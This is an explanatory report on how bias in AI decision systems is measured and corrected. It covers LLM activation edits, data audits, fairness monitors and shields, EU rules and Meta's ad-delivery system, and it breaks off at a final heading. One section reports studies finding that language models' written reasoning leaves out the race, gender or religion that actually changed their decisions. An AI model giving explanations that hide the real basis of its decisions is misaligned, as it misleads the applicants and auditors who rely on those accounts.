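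The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A simpler edit, which set the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The method requires the model's weights, so Karvonen and Marks could not try it on Claude, GPT-4o or Gemini, which also showed bias. They tested only two races, two genders and one occupation, on models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may need a different correction, since Gao and colleagues found that bias changes direction between generations of models. The edit might also fail to correct for some proxies, such as career breaks.

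For some employers, hiding names may be cheaper. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women when evaluating candidates in a Japanese corporate setting, even when told to ignore name and gender. Removing the name eliminated nearly all the effect. But hiding names wouldn't help with a clue such as a college affiliation, which the internal edit did handle.

### When removal fails

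Other attempts to remove race have been less successful. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) studied two Gemma-2 models using sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that translate activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In hospital discharge summaries, the feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. When the researchers strengthened this feature, the share of patients the models judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively.

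Switching the feature off helped with a simple task. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. That fell to 64% with an instruction to avoid stereotypes and to 46% with the feature off. On realistic tasks, such as assessing a patient's risk from clinical notes, switching off seven to nine race features changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by less than 3%. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race did better, reducing the racial difference in four of five tasks. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be entangled with medical concepts in these tasks, in which case removing it could make the diagnosis worse. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer of their models, which might partly explain their greater success, but Ahsan and Wallace saw no improvement when they edited five layers instead of one.

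Research from 2026 has also produced mixed results. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the gender direction from Mistral-7B lowered a measure of gender-related recommendations by 0.169 and barely changed the measure for race, which is the selective effect an auditor would want. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested three older methods for making Llama-2-7B prefer words of the other gender. They worked 81% to 93% of the time, but a newly trained classifier could still recover the original gender from the edited activations in 89% to 99% of cases, up from 78% before the edit. A new method reduced this to 63%, but also made a person's profession harder to recover. A change in a model's output is therefore weak evidence that the attribute has been removed from its activations.

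There is also a mathematical obstacle. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that removing an attribute can conflict with keeping the information a task requires. Suppose again that 50% of men and 30% of women are suitable for a job. Let m₁ be the average score of suitable applicants and m₀ that of unsuitable ones, and suppose that within each of these groups the score is the same for both sexes on average. Then

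- men average 0.5m₁ + 0.5m₀
- women average 0.3m₁ + 0.7m₀
- the difference is 0.2(m₁ − m₀).

Removing all trace of sex from the average scores requires this difference to be zero, so m₁ = m₀ and the score no longer separates suitable people from unsuitable ones on average. The alternative is to let the score treat equally suitable men and women differently. He and colleagues prove this for any score that is a weighted sum of the model's activations. In their study of the privacy of shared image data, standard removal left such traces in all four image models they tested on celebrity photographs. An auditor who reads that a provider has "removed gender" should therefore ask whether it did so across all applicants or among equally suitable ones.

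### Bias inside a model that gives fair answers

An internal test can find differences that don't appear in the model's decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) looked for a direction that represents a user's expertise by comparing activations for statements by experts and by novices. In three small open models, mentioning a user's race or gender shifted the activations along this direction but mostly did not affect the complexity of the answers. Mentioning a high or low income affected both.

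They then gave the models 111 résumés for an IT job, with names that signalled race and gender. Pushing Gemma-2 9B towards "novice" reduced its hiring rate from 78% to 53%, so the direction affects decisions. Candidates' positions along this direction differed by group, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. The interpretation is also uncertain for Llama-3 8B, because the candidates it rejected often scored higher on expertise than those it accepted.

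A regulator could hardly penalise a provider for such a difference if it never changes a decision. But it might change decisions with another prompt or after further training, so it is a good reason to run more paired résumé tests under realistic conditions.

### What a model's written reasoning leaves out

Auditors can't always detect bias by reading the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. Claude 4 Sonnet was biased, but its explanations left out race and gender. Karvonen and Marks found the same omission in three other biased commercial models, and Ahsan and Wallace found it even though they had changed the models' decisions by manipulating only race.

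Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such omissions:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests attributes that might influence a decision.
2. For each attribute, it writes two versions of many applications, one that strengthens the attribute and one that weakens or reverses it.
3. The audited model decides on both versions. The procedure discards any attribute that the model cites in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.
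4. A statistical test, corrected for the number of attributes, identifies which of the rest influenced the decisions.

The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. All the gender biases they detected favoured women and all the racial ones favoured minorities, usually by 2 to 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants with a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion had changed the decision. The procedure also found biases based on attributes the researchers had not specified in advance. Two models, for example, favoured loan applications written in a formal style, though a person has to judge whether that is unfair.

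When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, the procedure caught 85% of the planted biases. But it can test only the attributes that the first model suggests, so a clean result doesn't rule out bias involving other attributes.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics more often than the other models, bringing up one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But the procedure counts an attribute as mentioned even if the model calls it irrelevant. It would therefore miss the bias of a model that dismisses an applicant's heritage in writing but is influenced by it anyway. Training a model to reason at length didn't seem to help either. QwQ-32B had as many unmentioned biases in loan decisions as a similar model without that training.

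Bias in a model's reasoning also doesn't reliably predict bias in its answers. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found correlations below 0.6 between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers. Even at 0.6, bias in the reasoning would account for only about a third of the variation in the answers' bias. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, where the model needs the intermediate steps. Screening a résumé is easy enough that a model can produce a plausible justification for either decision.

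### Using a readable model instead

Rudin would avoid these difficulties by using readable models for high-stakes decisions. Rudin argues that an explanation of an opaque model can't match the model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. If the explanation matches 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

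Rudin also argues that opaque models cause practical errors. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider it separately, but some may not realise this. If clerks mistype 1% of COMPAS's 137 inputs, about 75% of defendants will have at least one error in their record, and few people could spot its effect on the score. Readable models can also end up more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1% on fixed data, but interpreting the results helped the team find and correct mistakes in the data.

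The main objection to readable models is that they may be less accurate. For data in tables, the loss is often small. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that explainable boosting machines, the additive type of model that Amsterdam used, are competitive with leading opaque methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, found that these models were among the best at predicting quantities. It found no consistent ranking for sorting cases into categories, so a lender deciding whom to approve would have to try several methods. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models do worse when the outcome depends on complex combinations of features.

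The loss can vary widely between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. On five datasets, the better of two traditional readable models, logistic regression and a decision tree, came within 0.05 of the best opaque model. On the other two, it fell short by 0.10 and 0.19. A newer kind of neural network, designed to be readable, reduced those losses to 0.06 and less than 0.01. A bank can measure the loss on its own data by training both kinds of model, and a regulator could reasonably ask it to do so before approving an opaque one.

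Text and images are harder because a single word or pixel means little on its own. One approach is to have a network score each text on concepts people can name, and base the decision only on those scores. *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024) reports that a model of this kind classified texts about as accurately as opaque language models, and that people could remove concepts they considered unfair. But an opaque network still computes the concept scores. If it gave applicants who write in a particular dialect a lower score for "professional tone", a reasonable-looking concept would hide the bias. Classifying texts is also much simpler than the open-ended work many language models now do. Rudin maintains that designers can build some forms of interpretability even into image models without losing accuracy.

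A readable model makes it easier to challenge a rule before anyone applies it. If a lender's model deducts 12 points for a career break, a regulator can see the deduction and ask the lender to justify it. But as in Amsterdam, showing how unequally the rule affects applicants would require data on them.

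## Can bias be caught in the data before the model is trained?

A provider can look for bias before it trains a model by auditing the training data. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) argues that this is the best time to start addressing problems that come from data, but adds that techniques for such audits are still largely missing.

### What a data audit checks

| What the auditor checks | Statistic |
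|---|---|
| Who is represented | Effective number of groups |
| Whether some labels go mostly to one group | Cramér's V |
| Whether the labels measure the right thing | An independent measure, compared between groups among people with the same label or score |
| Which features act as proxies | Error rate of the best guess at the protected attribute |
| What the provider filtered out | Share of each group's records that survive the filter |

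The effective number of groups is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each group's share of the records. Two equal groups give 2, while a 90/10 split gives 1.38.

A dataset can be balanced overall and still have too many or too few members of one group under a particular label. AffectNet is a large set of photographs from internet searches, used to train software that recognises emotions. In *Biased Heritage*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025) estimated the sex of the people in its training images and counted 142,931 women and 139,922 men, so the effective number of groups is almost 2. But women make up 60% of the happy faces and 28% of the angry ones. A model trained on these images could use a person's sex as a clue to their emotion.

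Cramér's V measures this kind of pairing. It is

V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1))),

where n is the number of records, k is the number of groups or the number of labels, whichever is smaller, and χ² measures how far the counts depart from what they would be if labels and groups were unrelated. V runs from 0, for no relation, to 1, when the label and the group match perfectly. For sex and emotion in AffectNet it comes to about 0.19.

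Photographs rarely come with a record of the person's sex or ethnicity, so auditors use software to infer it. The software's errors can hide an imbalance in the dataset, just as they can hide a gap in selection rates. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, propose a statistical test for face datasets that accounts for these errors.

Filters are harder to audit because the data they removed is usually gone. Suppose a provider's quality filter keeps 40% of web pages about men and 30% of those about women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.75, but the provider can calculate it only by counting the pages before discarding them.

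### A label that measures the wrong thing

Cramér's V does not show whether a difference in labels is real or comes from how they were produced. The best-known example of a misleading label comes from a commercial risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The score predicted health-care costs rather than illness, and less money is spent on Black patients because of unequal access to care.

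Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the bias cut the number of Black patients selected for extra care by more than half. Removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A simplified example shows how the choice of label does this. Suppose that each chronic illness adds $3,000 a year to a white patient's costs but only $2,000 to a Black patient's, and that the programme admits anyone with predicted costs above $7,000. A white patient qualifies with three illnesses, while a Black patient needs four. If the developer instead trains the model to predict the number of illnesses and sets the cut-off at three, both patients qualify with three.

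The cost model in this example predicts cost without error, so an auditor who took high cost as the true outcome would find equal error rates for both groups and pass the model. To catch the problem, the auditor needs a separate measure of illness to compare Black and white patients with the same score.

A new label may also be biased. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has fewer recorded diagnoses as well as lower bills, so counting diagnoses would still understate how ill some patients are. Other labels discussed above have the same weakness, since COMPAS predicts arrests rather than crimes, and Amsterdam's model learned from investigators' partly subjective judgements.

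### Can anyone guess the protected attribute from the inputs?

Checking inputs for proxies one at a time, as Upstart's monitor did, can miss a combination of them that reveals someone's sex or race. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) describes a test in which the auditor trains a model to guess the protected attribute from all the inputs together. If the best possible guesser does badly enough, no model that relies only on those inputs can fail the four-fifths rule.

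The proof uses a biased hiring model's decisions to guess whether each applicant is a man or a woman. One such model selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Guessing that everyone it selects is a man and everyone it rejects is a woman gives the wrong answer for the 50 rejected men and the 40 selected women. The balanced error rate, which is the average of the two groups' error rates, is therefore (0.50 + 0.40)/2 = 0.45, slightly better than the 0.50 of a coin toss.

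More generally, let β be the share of women a model selects. If its impact ratio is 0.8 or lower, it selects at least β/0.8 of the men, so the guesser's balanced error is at most

(1 − β/0.8 + β)/2 = 1/2 − β/8.

With β = 0.40, this threshold is 0.45. If nobody can guess applicants' sex from the inputs with a balanced error of 0.45 or less, then no model that uses those inputs and selects at least 40% of the women can have an impact ratio of 0.8 or lower. The auditor doesn't need to see the model, and the result also applies to models that haven't been built yet.

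The guarantee depends on the best possible guesser, but an auditor has only the ones they can train. A weak guesser could miss a proxy, and the auditor could then approve unsafe data. In Feldman and colleagues' experiments on three small or medium-sized datasets, the few wrongly approved cases were very close to the threshold. They also note that progress in machine learning makes the test more sensitive, because an algorithm that can find subtle proxies can also expose them.

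The test is little use when an employer selects very few people. Suppose a firm hires one of 100 men and none of 100 women. Its impact ratio is zero, but guessing sex from its decisions gives a balanced error of 0.495. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves that a decision rule can have disparate impact with a balanced error arbitrarily close to 0.5. An auditor with data on 1,000 people of each sex can measure balanced error only to within about 0.02, so they could not distinguish this firm's 0.495 from the 0.5 expected if decisions revealed nothing about sex.

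Text and images almost always fail for the opposite reason, because they reveal too much. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, trained a classifier that labelled perceived gender correctly in 97.2% of their own test images and in 95% and 90% of images from two other collections. If mistakes are equally common for men and women, the balanced error is between 0.03 and 0.10. The threshold never falls below 0.40, even for an employer who selects every man and 80% of the women, so photographs like these would fail at any selection rate. Résumés reveal sex and race through names, colleges and prose style.

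If a dataset fails the test, a model could use those inputs to discriminate, but a particular model may not. The auditor will therefore learn little from the test about a system that processes résumés or images of faces, and will have to examine the model.

Feldman and colleagues also propose altering data that fail. Their method ranks people within their own group, then gives everyone at the same rank the same value. In their made-up example, women tend to score higher on a test, and a woman with 750 points has the same rank among women as a man with 500 has among men, so both receive 625. A person's sex then can't be guessed from the score, but the change may also remove useful information. On a dataset about income, fully altering the data reduced a model's balanced accuracy from about 74% to 72%. On German credit data, where the protected attribute was age, it fell from about 72% to 50%,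 which is no better than guessing. The method works only for features that can be put in order, such as scores, and not for free text.

### Does biased data make a biased model?

Balanced data can produce a biased model. Suppose a firm's records contain equal numbers of men and women, with equal shares of good employees, but the recorded aptitude test scores predict performance well for men and poorly for women. A model that relies on the scores will make more mistakes about women. Skewed data can also produce a fair model, for instance if the developer corrects for the skew by reweighting during training, as *Faces of Fairness* (2025) points out.

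Dominguez-Catena and colleagues measured how closely bias in a model follows bias in its data. They made 66 versions of AffectNet, all with the same mix of emotions. Some had too many or too few women, or white people, across all emotions. Others had the imbalance in only one or two emotions, such as angry and sad. The researchers ran the process three times with different random choices, which gave 198 pairs of datasets and models.

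Cramér's V predicted fairly well which models would be biased. Its rank correlation with measures of model bias ranged from 0.53 to 0.70, while measures of overall representation had correlations weaker than 0.15. But in the versions that had only an overall imbalance, one correlation for representation rose to 0.83, so representation did matter when the stronger effect of skewed labels was absent. A provider with a limited budget should probably check first whether particular labels go mostly to one group. The models trained on biased data were also less accurate, so correcting the data might improve both fairness and accuracy.

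These datasets were artificial, and the most extreme ones had no women for some emotions. Girrbach and colleagues studied a real one, LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images from the web, and used software to label the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people in it. For each of 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", they calculated how often the accompanying images showed women rather than men. These shares explained 57% to 71% of the variation in how strongly CLIP, a model that matches images to text, associated each word with women. For Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a related collection, the figure was about 64%.

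This is strong evidence that much of the gender bias came from the data, but roughly a third of the variation remained unexplained. Some of that third may come from indirect associations, such as when a word often appears near another word linked to men. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with images of non-white people. Data audits may therefore be least useful for groups that rarely appear in the data.

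### Bias that appears after the first round of training

Language models go through several rounds of training, and each may change their biases. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous corpus. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) examined Dolma, a public corpus of about three trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female terms than with male ones. OLMo 7B, a model pretrained on Dolma, reproduced and slightly amplified this imbalance, while versions further trained to follow instructions showed less of it.

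Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed a newer model, OLMo 3, through three rounds of training after pretraining. They asked it for stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying the worker's gender. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first round and 3.14 times as high after the third. For an occupation where the pretrained model wrote about women half the time, the share of women would rise to about 70% and then 76%. Carpenters and mechanics were still nearly always men.

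The data for the first of these rounds did not predict the change. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly about men, which would suggest the opposite shift. The researchers only counted words and classified mentions, so something else in the data may explain the change. They also tested only one fairly small model. But the result is a warning against judging a finished chatbot by simple counts from its training data.

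According to *Position* (2026), developers can measure bias after training but cannot yet predict which changes to the data would produce the behaviour they want, so they proceed by trial and error.

Many auditors can't obtain the data. Thaler and colleagues chose OLMo because its corpus, Dolma, is public, whereas companies restrict access to the training data of commercial models. Dolma was so large that they examined a sample of 100,000 documents for each occupation. An employer who adapts a commercial model using its own hiring records can audit those records, but not the corpus originally used to train the model.

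### Tracing a biased decision back to the data

An auditor who has found a biased decision can try to trace it to the training examples that caused it. The direct way is to remove an example, retrain the model and see whether the decision changes, but repeating this for millions of examples would take far too much computation. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. These functions use the model's gradients to calculate how its weights would shift if that example counted for slightly less.

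Suppose a very simple model scores applicants with a career break by averaging ten past decisions, counting each of the two promotions as 1 and each of the eight refusals as 0. The score is 0.20. Removing one refusal would raise it to 2/9, or 0.222. An influence function estimates the change by subtracting the removed value from the average and dividing by the number of examples, which gives (0.20 − 0)/10 = 0.02. The estimated new score is 0.220, close to the true 0.222. In a deep network the calculation is much harder and the approximation less certain.

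The example also shows why tracing bias is difficult. Each refusal contributes only a little to the low score, so if managers refused all eight people unfairly, the auditor has to recognise the pattern across them. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) notes that methods for attributing decisions to data are not designed for biased labels. It instead constructs alternative training sets to show how label bias could affect the decision about one person.

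Chance in training means the same dataset can yield two different models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) criticise traditional attribution methods for ignoring this, and propose estimating how an example affects the whole range of models that training might produce. Some examples may leave an applicant's average score unchanged but make the score vary more from one training run to the next. An auditor who studied only one finished model would not see this variation.

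### Permission to use sensitive data

Most of these checks require knowing people's race, religion or health, which privacy law restricts. EU data protection law classes this information as special category data and generally forbids processing it without a specific justification. Sex and age are not special categories, so a European employer can usually check for bias against women more easily than for bias against an ethnic minority.

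In July 2026, the EU widened the exception that allows organisations to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, already allowed providers of high-risk systems to do this. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds an Article 4a to the Act, which extends the permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. These newly covered organisations can use the exception only if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

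Processing must be "strictly necessary" in every case, and the organisation has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
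- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

In January 2026, when the change was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities asked for strict limits of this kind, the National Law Review reported.

The condition about other data may rule out some uses. An employer can test whether a language model reacts to ethnic names by inventing applicants, so it would struggle to justify using real people's ethnicity for that purpose. It could more easily justify using that data to compare selection rates among its actual applicants, because invented applicants cannot supply those rates.

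The ban on access by other parties could also make independent audits harder. Read literally, it stops a provider from giving the records to an outside auditor. The provider could run the auditor's tests itself and pass on the totals, as Amsterdam did for Lighthouse Reports, but the auditor would then have to trust those totals. Once the provider had deleted the data, nobody could repeat the tests.

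The extension to deployers and other systems is a permission, and Article 4a states that it creates no duty to look for bias. The permission also does not give organisations data they never collected. A bank that has not asked its customers about their ethnicity still has to ask them or infer it, and customers may reasonably refuse to answer.

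## Can a system detect and correct its own bias?

A provider can build both detection and correction into a system as safeguards. Detection measures the gap between groups as the system runs, and correction changes the model or its decisions to narrow that gap. A provider needs both, because a correction can fail unnoticed. Amsterdam corrected its welfare model before the pilot, but only the investigations that followed showed that the correction had failed.

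### Correcting the data, the training or the decisions

One way to correct bias is to edit a model's internal representation of race or sex. Older methods instead change the training data, the training objective or the final decisions.

Reweighting, which Amsterdam used, changes how much each training case counts. The usual weight is

w = (group's share of cases × label's share of cases) / share of cases with both.

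In the earlier example, half the cases were non-Western, half were marked for investigation and 30% were both, so each case that was both gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5/0.3 = 0.83.

A developer can instead build fairness into the training goal. Ordinary training minimises the model's error. A fairness penalty changes the goal to

error + λ × gap,

where λ sets the price of a gap. Suppose one model has an error of 0.20 and a gap of 0.10, and another has an error of 0.21 and a gap of 0.04. With λ = 0.1 the totals are 0.210 and 0.214, so training favours the first model. With λ = 0.5 they are 0.25 and 0.23, so it favours the fairer one. Some developers set a maximum gap instead and minimise the error within it. Either way, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up, which is the question Upstart and its monitor couldn't settle.

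The third method leaves the model unchanged and uses a different cut-off for each group. Suppose a model scores applicants from 0 to 100 and, as in earlier examples, 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are suitable. The table compares three ways of using the scores.

| Rule | Suitable men selected | Suitable women selected | Unsuitable men selected | Unsuitable women selected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
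| Cut-off of 60 for everyone | 40 of 50 | 18 of 30 | 10 of 50 | 21 of 70 | 147 of 200 |
| Cut-off of 60 for men, 50 for women | 40 of 50 | 24 of 30 | 10 of 50 | 35 of 70 | 139 of 200 |
| Equalized odds | 30 of 50 | 18 of 30 | 15 of 50 | 21 of 70 | 132 of 200 |

With a single cut-off, suitable men have an 80% chance of selection and suitable women have a 60% chance. Lowering the women's cut-off to 50 raises suitable women's chance to 80%, which satisfies equal opportunity. But the employer then selects half of the unsuitable women and a fifth of the unsuitable men, which violates equalized odds.

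These scores are less informative about women than about men, and no cut-off can add the missing information. To equalise both rates, the employer has to discard information about men. In the last row, it randomly picks 70% of the men who score at least 60 and 20% of those who score less. Men's rates then match women's, but no woman is better off. This is the most accurate rule that satisfies equalized odds using these cut-offs. The researchers Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell call such a result levelling down.

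Separate cut-offs also make a person's sex or race part of the decision. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using such cut-offs on employment-related tests.

### Levelling down in census data

In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) measured the drawbacks of these corrections on Folktables, a set of prediction tasks built from US census surveys. Tomar compared ordinary models with corrected ones on four of the tasks, including predictions of income and employment, across 28 divisions of the data per task, and ran each comparison with five random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so changing it shows how much a result varies by chance.

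Equalized-odds cut-offs narrowed the gap between groups defined by both race and sex by 8.7 percentage points. But accuracy fell by 13.3 points, both for the whole population and for the worst-served group.

Those figures overstate the loss, because the cut-off method targets balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with positive and negative outcomes, while the ordinary models target plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 points for the worst-served group. Greater equality therefore came from making the model worse all round, even for the worst-served group. Tomar also found that the loss was no more concentrated in any one group than chance would produce. Reweighting had little effect on accuracy.

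Several of the experiment's other results no longer look alarming when compared with ordinary reruns, in which the auditor has complete data and changes only the random seed.

| What happened | Rate | Rate in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs narrowed a race or sex gap but left some combined groups worse off | 94.2% | 55.0% |
| The same, counting only models within one point of ordinary accuracy | 61.7% | 55.0% |
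| The worst-served group changed, among cases where its accuracy fell | 73.4% | 58.4% |
| Hiding some people's race and sex changed which method the audit recommended | 37.3% | 53.8% |

The second row matters most to a provider choosing a method, because few would accept a large loss of accuracy. Only 1.7% of the cases in the first row avoided such a loss, and the margin of error for the 61.7% figure includes 55.0%. In the last row, rerunning the audit with a new seed changed its recommendation more often than hiding data did. This comparison is inexact because the new seed also changed which records the audit sampled. Even so, the audit recommended a different correction on half of its reruns, which makes it a weak basis for choosing one.

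### Monitoring every decision

A runtime monitor is software that updates an estimate of the gap between groups after each decision. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) gives the example of a lender whose monitor reports, after every loan decision, a confidence interval for the difference in average credit scores between two groups. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors for demographic parity, equal opportunity and other fairness measures, and each update took less than a millisecond.

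A monitor that recalculates an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every decision will eventually be wrong by chance, just like an auditor who runs an ordinary test after every query. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) therefore distinguishes pointwise soundness, where the interval at any one moment has a 95% chance of being right, from uniform soundness, where there is a 95% chance that all the intervals are right. Statisticians call a series of intervals with uniform soundness a confidence sequence.

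One simple way to build a confidence sequence is to spread the permitted 5% risk over every future moment. Suppose applicants arrive in pairs, one man and one woman. After pair n, the monitor can use up a risk of α = 0.05/(n(n + 1)), because these amounts add up to 0.05 however long it runs. A standard bound on averages, Hoeffding's inequality, then gives a margin of

√(2 ln(2/α)/n).

With continuous checking, the margin is 0.19 after 1,000 pairs, compared with 0.09 when the same data is checked only once. After 10,000 pairs it is 0.07, compared with 0.03. Better constructions give smaller margins, but continuous checking is always somewhat less precise than a single check.

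A monitor can also test continuously by betting. It starts with an imaginary £1 and ignores every pair in which the model makes the same decision about both people. If men and women have the same selection rate, the remaining pairs are like tosses of a fair coin. Before each one, the monitor bets a fifth of its money that the model selected the man, so it gains 20% if the bet is right and loses 20% if it is wrong. If the selection rates are equal, the monitor has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, so reaching £20 is good evidence of bias.

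Suppose the model selects 50% of men and 40% of women. In half the pairs, it then selects only one of the two people, and in 60% of those pairs that person is the man. The money grows by about 2% per bet on average and typically reaches £20 after 150 bets, or 300 pairs. The operator can check the total as often as it likes without raising the risk of a false alarm.

### What a monitor needs

A monitor needs data on each person's group, and it also needs true outcomes to measure equal opportunity. A lender may wait years to learn whether borrowers repay, and by then the model may have made thousands of additional biased decisions.

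Someone also has to choose the measure in advance, because the guarantee against false alarms no longer holds if the operator can switch measures after seeing the results. The guarantee depends, too, on assumptions about how the system can change. A monitor that assumes a constant gap may miss a new problem. If the gap is zero for 9,000 decisions and 0.20 for the next 1,000, the average over all 10,000 is only 0.02. Restricting the estimate to recent decisions would reveal the change, but the margin of error would be wider because there are fewer cases.

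### Shields that change decisions

Unlike a monitor, which only raises an alarm, a shield overrides some of the model's decisions to keep the gap within a limit. *Fairness Shields* (2024) describes one type that guarantees the limit in every run when the number of decisions is fixed in advance, and tries to do so with as little interference as possible. The paper reports that the loss of useful decisions was small in most of its experiments. The loss was larger under tighter limits and smaller for models already trained to be fair.

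Suppose an employer will decide on ten men and ten women, and the gap between their selection rates can be at most 0.10. It has selected five of the ten men and three of the first nine women, and the last applicant is a woman. Rejecting her would leave a gap of 0.20, so the shield has to select her regardless of how the model rates her application. If she had applied earlier, her qualifications might have decided the outcome. The shield keeps the gap within the limit, but it can make an individual's result depend on the order of applications.

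The other three types work over repeated periods, and their guarantee holds only if each period includes enough people from each group. If only one woman applies in a month, the women's selection rate is either 0 or 1, so neither decision can bring it within 0.10 of a men's rate of 0.50.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta built a correction of this kind for housing advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In June 2022 the US government sued the company, alleging that the algorithms it used to choose who saw the ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. A court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty, and agreed to develop what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS), according to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

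An advertiser first chooses a target audience, and Meta's algorithms then decide which members of that audience see the ad. Engineers at Meta (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*) describe how VRS intervenes:

1. It counts the ad's impressions, meaning the times the ad appears on someone's screen, and calculates each group's share.
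2. It compares these shares with each group's share of all the ad impressions that went to the target audience over the previous 30 days. Half the sum of the absolute differences is what Meta calls the variance. If the expected shares are 50% men and 50% women, and the actual ones are 40% and 60%, the variance is 10%.
3. When the ad next competes for space on a user's screen, VRS can raise the ad's bid to make it more likely to win. It repeats the measurement as new impressions come in.

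Users tell Meta their sex but not their race, so Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. It adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy. The part of VRS that adjusts bids to correct bias never receives a user's race or sex. It relies on a numerical summary of the user's profile, which acts as a proxy, and a signal showing which groups have seen too few of the ads. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if VRS succeeds, the effect is the same as using race and sex directly.

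The settlement set targets for the share of housing ads that must stay within a given variance. The table shows the final targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, and the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
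| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, was the outside reviewer. Meta proposed and paid it, with the government's consent. Its results matched Meta's exactly on every target, but the match offers limited reassurance because Guidehouse calculated its results from totals that Meta supplied and could not count the impressions itself.

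The reviewer, Guidehouse, tested Meta's calculations on invented data in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023). In that test, the privacy noise raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7%, which made Meta's performance look worse. The noise also made results for single ads unreliable. Over 30 calculations from the same data, one ad's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%. The results also depended on how sure Meta had to be of someone's race before counting them.

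### What happened to the ads

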